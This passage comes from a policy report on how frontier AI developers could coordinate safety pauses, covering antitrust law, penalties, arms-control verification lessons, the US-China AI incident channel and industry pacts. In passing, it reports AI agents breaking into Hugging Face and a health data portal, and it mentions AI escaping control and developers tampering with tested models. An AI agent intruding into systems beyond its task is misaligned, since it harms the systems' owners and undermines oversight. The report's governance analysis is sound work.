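|---|---|---|
| A law requires every developer to pause | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |
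| Each developer sets and obeys its own gate | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Developers share test methods and safety research | Low | Nobody's products are limited, and the 1984 Act may apply |
| Developers warn one another of attacks and vulnerabilities | Low | This resembles the sharing of cyber threats |
| Developers exchange test results for unreleased models | Moderate, or high if release dates are included | The results reveal rivals' plans |
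| Each developer signs with one auditor, whose finding pauses them all | High | One company's failed test cuts another's output |
| Developers agree directly to pause together | Highest | A court may find the agreement illegal per se |

A joint pause becomes legally riskier as its terms become firmer. Felstead points out that commitments, notification duties, verification and penalties all help to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Removing them to reduce this risk leaves something close to voluntary pausing.

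### When disclosure is unlawful

Competitors can break the law just by exchanging information, if it helps them act together. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit alleging that Atlantic City casino hotels gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to the same pricing software. The court found it plausible that this amounted to an unlawful agreement, Legal 500 reports. Another appeals court rejected a similar case about Las Vegas in 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), both rulings depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information.

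These cases concern prices, and no court has applied them to AI test results. But they are a warning for any scheme that relies on a trusted intermediary, because the hotels also shared their data through an outside firm. Suppose A tells an intermediary that its new model has crossed a hacking threshold and will be released in March. If the intermediary passes on both facts, B knows it can safely delay its release until February. Customers then wait longer for B's model, even though neither company has promised anything.

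Current, company-specific information is the most useful for catching a breach, but also the riskiest to exchange. An intermediary could reduce the risk by reporting only whether each company is complying, without dates, prices or product plans. The companies could also send notices to safety staff who take no part in release decisions. Mondaq similarly advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly and to keep making their own decisions.

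Uncertainty about antitrust law may already have limited safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models that were already public. ICLE, a US centre for law and economics, cites the suggestion that antitrust concerns discourage companies from including unreleased models. This is weak evidence, because trade secrecy could also explain the choice, but the possibility matters because unreleased models are the ones an evaluation gate most needs to cover.

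### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei's September essay asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman agreed that federal safety rules would help, but said "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Lehane compared this to the way airlines and aircraft makers cooperate on safety, according to Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026).

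The two companies disagree less than it seems. Lehane was defending conversations about safety, which are near the top of the table. Amodei also wants limits on training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI, which are at the bottom, and he said some coordination on these would need government support. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

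Critics of the request fear that safety would be an excuse for a cartel. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being a duopoly that wanted a pretext to form a cartel, as Clubic reports. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Smaller developers have more to lose, and Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected to rules that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" would write under a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral, explains that an evaluation gate could serve a cartel because a company that helps set the threshold also influences when a competitor's model may pass it.

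That kind of abuse has a precedent. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a national fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, the Supreme Court refused to shield the steel conduit makers from antitrust liability.

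In a reply quoted by Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports part of this argument. Firms in the model give up profit growth when they pace together, whereas a normal cartel profits from the restriction itself, so the firms would have no reason to agree if there were no danger.

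But the model leaves out the cost of the race. Real developers spend enormous sums on chips, and a joint slowdown could let them spend less while keeping their customers. They would then have a financial motive as well as a safety one. A designer can't remove the suspicion this creates, but can make a pact less useful as a cartel. Outsiders should set the thresholds, newcomers should face the same tests, and each halt should end automatically unless new evidence justifies renewing it. The companies should also remain free to compete on price and on every model that has passed the tests.

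### The position of the US authorities

The FTC and the Justice Department share responsibility for federal competition law. Neither had offered an exemption by autumn 2026, though their leaders differed in tone.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, since both could protect them from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he was considering updating the agencies' guidance on cybersecurity. He promised a meeting to any frontier developer that wanted one, and said on 17 September that none had asked.

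Under that guidance, issued in 2014, companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats, such as attack signatures and defensive measures. According to Mondaq, it probably does not extend to capabilities, release timing or the pace of development. The agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among those that asked for the replacement to cover AI safety.

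Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department would challenge a specific plan. This is the most practical first step for a scheme for sharing tests or threshold notices. Neither a letter nor new guidelines would bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, though a judge might find either persuasive.

Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted guidance but not a formal exemption. One warned that courts and agencies have no authority to weigh safety against lost competition, and that if they did, they might be asked to do the same for many other social goals. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the specialists, but in mid-November they were still asking for clarity that the agencies had not provided.

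### Bills that would create a safe harbour

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026, and members of the House introduced a companion bill the same day. Senator Schiff's office, in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), describes the bill's protection for companies as an affirmative defence. A company could still face a lawsuit, but it would win if it proved it had worked with rivals in good faith and only on a security risk the bill covers.

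The bill would let companies coordinate "limited delays or restrictions" as well as share information, according to PRIA's summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and courts could halt conduct that harmed competition or made the security risk worse. A short joint pause after a failed hacking test might qualify. Kitson lists the risks covered as biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, so a pause meant to slow AI research by AI might not qualify.

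Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In September, Kitson thought that any AI law was unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

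Felstead considers a legal duty to stop the cleanest solution, because it would remove most of the antitrust problem. It would also reduce the fear of a cartel, since Congress or a regulator would set the threshold. He sees no sign that Congress is about to impose one.

### Competition law in the European Union

A pact that is lawful in the United States could still break EU law. The EU bans agreements that restrict competition and concerted practices, in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that exchanging information can be enough to break these rules. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover.

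EU law allows a restrictive agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, if consumers share the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. A pause tied to a dangerous test result is more likely to meet these conditions than a general slowdown. The EU's competition chief may need persuading, since Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports her argument that competition itself reduces AI risks.

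Clubic describes how German carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust gases and agreed not to clean them more thoroughly than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion for this agreement. An AI pact should therefore set a minimum level of safety and leave every member free to do more.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters cheating only if it outweighs the gain. In the baseline of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a month's delay costs a lab about 2.5% of its value by lowering its odds of winning the market. By the same reasoning, a month gained in secret is worth about as much. Clubic reports valuations of $1 trillion or more for OpenAI and Anthropic. At $1 trillion, the month is worth roughly $25 billion, though this is only a rough estimate because the 2.5% rests on assumptions.

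If a cheater keeps its gain even when caught, a fine has to be at least the gain divided by the chance of being caught to deter cheating. A month's head start is worth $25 billion, so with a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be at least $50 billion. The table compares the available sanctions with the $25 billion gain.

| Sanction | Who can trigger it | Size | Better suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
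| Rivals resume racing | Any party that detects a breach | Possibly larger than the gain, but everyone pays | Gate |
| Contract penalty | The other parties, through a court or arbitrator | Up to about the rivals' loss | Gate |
| Loss of certification | The certifier | Depends on customers and courts | Gate |
| Loss of insurance | The insurer | Small for a company worth $1 trillion | Disclosure |
| FTC action for deception | The FTC | Usually no fine at first; $5 billion in the largest case | Disclosure |
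| EU AI Act | The European Commission | $600 million on revenue of $20 billion, plus removal from the market | Disclosure, and gates on release |
| Compulsory audits | The auditor, then a regulator | Up to $1 million a day in a federal draft | Disclosure |

#### Retaliation and contracts

A return to racing is the only sanction that companies can impose without anyone's permission, because a company that leaves a pact is simply competing again. The threat is a stronger deterrent when racing is more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, two evenly matched firms each lose 14% of their value by racing when the hazard is 0.9, but only 4% when it is 0.6, and below 0.5 the threat does not deter. Racing is also a poor response to small breaches, such as a late report, because it puts everyone at risk.

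Contract penalties can be more proportionate, but US courts won't enforce a clause that sets damages far above the likely loss. In Gan's baseline, a cheater gains $25 billion from its two rivals, which lose about $12.5 billion each if all three labs are worth the same. A $25 billion penalty would match that loss, but if cheaters have an even chance of being caught, deterrence requires $50 billion, which a court might not enforce. Contracts therefore work best where detection is nearly certain, as with the halt of a very large training run. Courts also won't enforce penalties in a pact that breaks antitrust law.

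#### Certification and insurance

A certificate has value if customers demand it or if it protects its holder in court. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. A certifier could withdraw the certificate when a developer ignored an evaluation gate, without proving how much anyone had lost. Rival developers should have no vote on withdrawal, because a joint decision to exclude a competitor can be an illegal boycott.

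An insurer can raise its price, refuse to renew or reject a claim if the developer misstated its risks. This gives the developer a reason to disclose accurately to the insurer. But insurers normally reconsider a policy once a year, and the largest developers can afford to carry many losses themselves. These sanctions would hurt a small company more.

#### Broken promises and the FTC

The FTC can act against deceptive statements that matter to customers. A developer could be liable if it publicly promises to stop at a certain test result, keeps using that promise to sell its products, and secretly carries on. It could also be liable for publishing a false test score. Vague promises, which are common in company frameworks, are harder to enforce. A company can also withdraw a promise openly before it acts, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

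When a company is first caught deceiving consumers, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop rather than a fine. Violating that order can bring a fine of more than $50,000 per violation. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion, a fifth of the yardstick, for violating a 2012 order. A penalty that came seven years after the order would be far too slow to protect a pause.

An advantage of FTC enforcement is that the agency can punish a company for breaking a firm public promise without there being an agreement between companies to challenge under antitrust law. To avoid such an agreement, each company must decide on its promise independently. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to set out its terms for ending a price war. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude. A developer that announces it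 will pause if its rivals do should therefore take legal advice on the wording.

#### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and can test a model itself if the documents are not enough. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a serious risk. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine a developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand.

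A withdrawal can cost more than the fine. A company with revenue of $20 billion that earns a fifth of it in the EU would lose about $330 million in sales a month, so its losses would exceed the $600 million maximum fine within two months. But they would take more than six years to reach the $25 billion yardstick. The Commission enforces the Act and not private pacts, so developers who want it to police their gate have to write the gate into the safety frameworks they give the AI Office.

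#### Compulsory audits

Audits mainly increase the chance of being caught. A draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have required the largest developers to undergo two outside audits a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A month of violations would cost at most $30 million, or about 0.1% of the yardstick. A company that began to cheat just after one audit would have six months before the next, far longer than a leading model usually keeps its lead.

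Illinois's SB 315 brings outside audits into state law. California's AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state, and would set rules to keep them independent of the companies they examine. Federal law may replace some of these provisions. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the federal draft, would rely on independent verification organisations. According to Trahan's office, the Act would also preempt the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

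#### Taking back the lead

A regulator could also make the offender stop while its rivals continue. If a month of delay costs a company about as much as a month's head start earns it, and the company has a 50% chance of being caught, the halt must last two months for every month gained to offset the expected benefit of the violation. The regulator would not need to estimate profits, because the penalty would grow with the value of a head start. A halt would also reduce the danger, whereas a fine would leave the model in use.

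No US agency has a clear power to impose such a halt for breaking a pact between developers. The nearest proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of a push to make developers able to shut down their most powerful systems. Until such a law exists, developers could agree by contract to let an arbitrator order a halt, but only if the pact itself is lawful.

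## What arms control agreements show about limits and transparency

Governments have negotiated arms control treaties for a century. Some limited weapons, much as an evaluation gate limits models, and others required members to disclose what weapons they had.

| Agreement | What the parties agreed | How they checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five powers capped their battleships and aircraft carriers | No inspections; they told one another about new ships | Ended in 1936, after Japan gave notice |
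| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A ban on biological weapons, with yearly declarations since 1987 | No inspections | Still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | No underground nuclear test above 150 kilotons | Distant seismometers, later also measurements at the test site | In force only from 1990 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | The United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles | Inspections on site until 2001 | Ended in 2019 |
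| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Members let one another fly over their territory and take photographs | The flights themselves | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |

### A threshold that the two sides measured differently

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest match to an evaluation gate, because compliance depended on measuring each test's yield against a limit of 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody can predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

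Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves recorded abroad. But the same bomb produces stronger waves at some sites than at others. The Soviet site near Semipalatinsk sits on hard, old rock that carries waves well, whereas the hotter rock deep under Nevada absorbs part of them. According to published seismological formulas, a test of Y kilotons has a magnitude of about 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y at Semipalatinsk and 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y in Nevada. A 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would therefore register about 6.08. Applying the Nevada formula to that magnitude would give a yield of about 470 kilotons.

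American officials corrected for the difference, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small. From 1984 the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, and it would not ratify the treaty without better measurements. But *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

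In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The visiting scientists used seismometers and a cable buried near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the yield. A protocol signed in 1990 allowed the cable method for any test planned above 50 kilotons. When the treaty came into force that December, little testing remained for it to limit. The Soviet Union had held its last test in October, and the United States held its last in 1992.

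The cable greatly changed what each side could prove. Officials put the margin of error at about a factor of 2 for seismic estimates and about 1.3 for the cable. Suppose these are 95% margins on a logarithmic scale, and a government makes an accusation only when a legal test would have at most a 2.5% chance of producing a reading that high.

| | Seismometers | Cable |
|---|---|---|
| Reading needed for an accusation | 300 kilotons | 195 kilotons |
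| Chance of catching one test of 225 kilotons | 21% | 86% |

If seismometers were the only check, a country could exceed the limit by half and usually escape an accusation over any single test. Many tests would reveal a pattern, since random errors average out. But averaging would not remove the error from using the wrong formula for the rock, because that error is in the same direction every time.

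AI tests can go wrong in both ways. Extra runs make the estimate of a model's success rate more precise, but if the testers give the model poor tools, every run will understate what the model can do. Before agreeing on a gate, two developers could conduct their own version of the 1988 experiment. Each would let the other test one of its unreleased models, and they would then compare the two sets of scores and settle why they differed.

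The superpowers accepted the limit before they had good measurements. Both said they would respect it from 1976, 14 years before ratification. A threshold can therefore restrain the parties while they still disagree about how to measure compliance, although in this case the disagreement also led to years of accusations.

### Inspections that covered only part of a missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them. A complete ban is easier to check than a cap, because finding a single banned missile proves a breach and inspectors don't need to know the total.

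Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each listed the missiles it covered and where they were kept. Inspectors could visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first, and some lived beside one factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. American inspectors could X-ray enough of each missile to tell the two apart, and could look inside eight missile containers a year. Neither country's inspectors studied the other's warheads, which were removed before the missiles were destroyed.

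Rosenbacke and colleagues cite these inspections as evidence that rivals can check each other. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled, but the ban had no end date. American intelligence officials later said that Russia had probably begun developing a banned cruise missile by the mid-2000s. The United States made the accusation public in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, while Russia maintained that the missile's range was within the limit. Continuing the inspections might not have exposed the missile, since they covered only declared sites. Still, the case suggests that the right to inspect should last as long as the limit and extend to undeclared sites.

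### Declarations and observation flights

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations about high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. In 1991 they expanded the declarations to cover vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. In most years since, fewer than half of the members have submitted a declaration.

The Soviet Union submitted declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention while it ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992, after the Soviet collapse. Russia admitted the earlier weapons programme in its declaration that year. If nobody can check a declaration, its accuracy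 depends on the honesty of whoever files it, and the same would apply to a developer's account of its unreleased models.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme while exposing secrets from American biodefence work and drug companies.

The Open Skies Treaty let members gather their own evidence instead of relying on each other's statements. A member could fly an unarmed aircraft over another's territory after giving 72 hours' notice. The host examined the aircraft and sent its own people on the flight. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Any member could obtain copies of the pictures. Members flew more than 1,500 missions after the treaty came into force in 2002.

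Disputes about access and misuse weakened the arrangement. The United States complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border and used images of American infrastructure to choose targets. The United States withdrew, and Russia later did too. For AI, the equivalent of an observation flight is an agreed test run by a rival's evaluator. This would be more convincing than a published score, but the developers would first have to agree on how much access the evaluator gets.

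### Unequal limits for five navies

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. All five also stopped laying down new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. The leaders therefore kept their lead, which avoids the difficulty in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leading firm has to let its rival catch up. But Japan came to resent its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits ended for everyone two years later.

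The powers managed without inspectors because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. They told one another when they began a new ship and how large it would be. These reports were less reliable for smaller ships, and Japan and Italy built cruisers heavier than the agreed limit of 10,000 tons.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships but not the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build cruisers instead. A second treaty, in 1930, capped cruisers for the United States, Britain and Japan. A pact that limited only large training runs could similarly lead AI developers to use their spare chips for automated research.

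### When inspection reveals too much

Arms races cost both sides money, yet states seldom agree to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that this is because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to endanger the country they inspect. For example, they might learn where its weapons are or how weak its defences are. A deal is possible only if some level of access is enough to catch cheating but too little to endanger the country.

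Coe and Vaynman support this with three cases that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq shows that the fear can be justified. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

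Inspecting model weights is riskier than inspecting missiles, because an inspector who copies the weights can run the model, while a photograph of a missile doesn't let anyone fire it. Training methods are even harder to protect, since an inspector can remember a useful idea and a rival can apply it without leaving a trace.

A developer that doubts racing is dangerous should accept less risk of a leak from inspections, so it will insist on much tighter secrecy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, matched firms lose 14% of their value by racing at a hazard of 0.9, and 4% at 0.6. If a leak would cost a firm 40% of its value, then to avoid the race it should accept inspections with up to a 35% chance of a leak in the first case, but only 10% in the second.

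Several methods reduce the exposure, and most have a precedent in nuclear arms control:

- Inspect something less sensitive. The INF Treaty dealt with missiles and left warheads alone. Compute accounting would likewise leave the weights closed.
- Let out only the answer. Nuclear scientists designed devices that would measure a warhead and show a green or red light, hiding the measurements. A threshold notice would do the same for AI, with an evaluator running the test inside the developer's building.
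- Share control of the equipment. Under the 1990 nuclear testing protocol, the visiting side brought duplicate sets of instruments, so that the host could examine one set while the visitors used the other. A developer could take apart one copy of the testing software in the same way.
- Use a trusted intermediary, whose staff have less use for a training method than a rival's engineers do.
- Delay the details. A training method loses value as competitors find better ones, so a developer could release full records after a few months.

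Each of these measures also makes cheating easier to hide. A chip count gives little information about what the chips are used for, and a passing result can be wrong if the developer has tampered with the model being tested. Delaying the release of details also means cheating takes longer to detect.

### How well the comparison holds

Arms control treaties bound states, which have no authority above them. American developers should find an agreement easier to keep than the superpowers did, because courts and regulators can enforce a lawful one. But developers face antitrust law, which does not constrain governments negotiating with each other. Their secrets are also already less secure than those of states, because researchers move between companies. The treaties are a better guide to an agreement between the United States and China than to one among American developers.

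Missiles are easier to count than AI capabilities are to measure. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that assessments of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. They fear that this could lead to war, with each side expecting to win. Even so, they want the United States to pursue cooperation on safety, and say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

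In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is more hopeful because advanced training needs thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can count. He concludes that, with preparation, checking compliance with an AI treaty need not be harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. The preparation is demanding and includes inventing ways to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets, and building a partial inspection system before governments want a full one.

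Commercial use weakens the analogy further, because intermediate-range missiles had no civilian market. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that agreements are hardest to reach when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is spread widely through the economy. Inspectors then have to see much sensitive but innocent activity to find a violation. Both AI and biology fit this description. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, which is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspections. By this reasoning, limits on very large training runs, which take place at a few sites, have better prospects than limits on how companies use their models.

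A more serious difference is how quickly AI changes. The nuclear testing treaty took 16 years to come into force. If each leading AI model held the lead for seven weeks, about 120 could take it in that time. Even the INF Treaty took six years from the opening of talks. An AI agreement would therefore need a standing body that can revise tests and thresholds without a new treaty.

Restraint should be easier with AI than with missiles in one respect. An AI system that escapes control may harm its own developer and country, not just an adversary, so each side has a reason to hold back whatever the other does. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is a reason not to rely on this motive. The leak came from a Soviet biological weapons programme and killed Soviet citizens, but the government hid the cause and continued the programme for more than a decade.

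Members of the nuclear non-proliferation regime were more likely to seek nuclear weapons when there had been more violations in recent years, according to a study of 1968 to 2010 that Kaplow summarises in *Research*, an overview of his publications. He attributes this to uncertainty, since each member will comply only as long as others do and judges them by the regime's record. The pattern could have other causes, such as regional conflicts that lead several states to seek the bomb at once. If Kaplow is right, and if the finding also applies to AI, an AI pact should start with modest promises that the parties can visibly keep.

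### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These are confidence-building measures, which aim to prevent misunderstandings and do not limit either country's weapons or models. They resemble capability disclosure more than an evaluation gate, though neither country has promised to reveal what its models can do.

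According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to AI talks with China in Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. In November 2024, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments.

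The September announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were nearly identical. The main difference was that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Neither text defined "incident". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House also gave no starting date and did not explain what information the two sides would share.

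In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes specialists on which AI incidents might trigger a notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

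Triolo's version would catch incidents sooner but produce many more calls. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to the Australian government, a health data portal. If they had entered a Chinese network instead, Beijing might have suspected a deliberate attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche said it was unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident was an accident.

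A channel can pass on only what governments know. Triolo said both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. California already has such a rule, but its reports go to a state office. Even a federal rule would not have helped while OpenAI didn't know its agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to make a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to.

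Two months of diplomacy produced more statements but few details. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be the most useful part of the dialogue for a future gate, since a shared threshold requires compatible tests. It also carries the risk that Bucknall and colleagues raised about sharing test methods with a rival. In a parallel case, Kaplow and Robert Brown found that states receiving international help with the nuclear fuel cycle, meant for peaceful use, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

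Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese account said AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. Both governments could sincerely claim to comply while disagreeing about whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

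The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Sullivan's remark about traps suggests how Beijing may interpret such timing.

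Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Gilad Abiri's more ambitious proposal, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), was that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, and Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

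## What the existing pacts among AI companies require

AI developers have signed several safety pacts, usually with a government as host or co-signer. The earliest are the commitments they made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Four more arrangements followed in autumn 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic and OpenAI made matching pledges to admit outside evaluators, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, three began planning a standards body, and ten joined the Paris Call, a declaration hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

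| Pact | What triggers restraint | What companies reveal | Who checks | What follows a breach | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nothing | New models' abilities and limits, at release | Nobody | Nothing stated | xAI, Chinese developers |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risk above a limit that each company sets for itself | Their safety frameworks | Each company itself | Nothing stated | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
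| Access pledges, September 2026 | Nothing | Internal work, to outside evaluators | The evaluators | Nothing stated | Google, Meta, xAI |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nothing | Nothing to the public | An outside auditor and a board committee | Nothing stated | Microsoft, Chinese developers |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No shared limit | Abilities, risks and serious incidents | Independent evaluators | Nothing stated | Google, Meta, xAI, Chinese developers |
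| Standards body, planned | Undecided | Incidents | Auditors that the body certifies | Undecided | Meta and many open-source developers, at first |

If a developer found, halfway through training, that its new model could break into a well-defended network without human help, the 2023 commitments would require it to describe this ability when it released the model. The Seoul commitments would require it to stop if the danger exceeded its own limit and no safeguard could reduce it. Under the Accord, the company's monitoring should detect the ability and its auditor should confirm that the monitoring works, but training could continue. Under the Paris Call, the company would disclose the risk and keep a means of shutting the model down. None of these pacts would require rivals to stop work.

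Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed only the Accord, while Microsoft and Mistral signed only the Paris Call. A common rule would have to cover nearly all of these companies, as well as the leading Chinese developers.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

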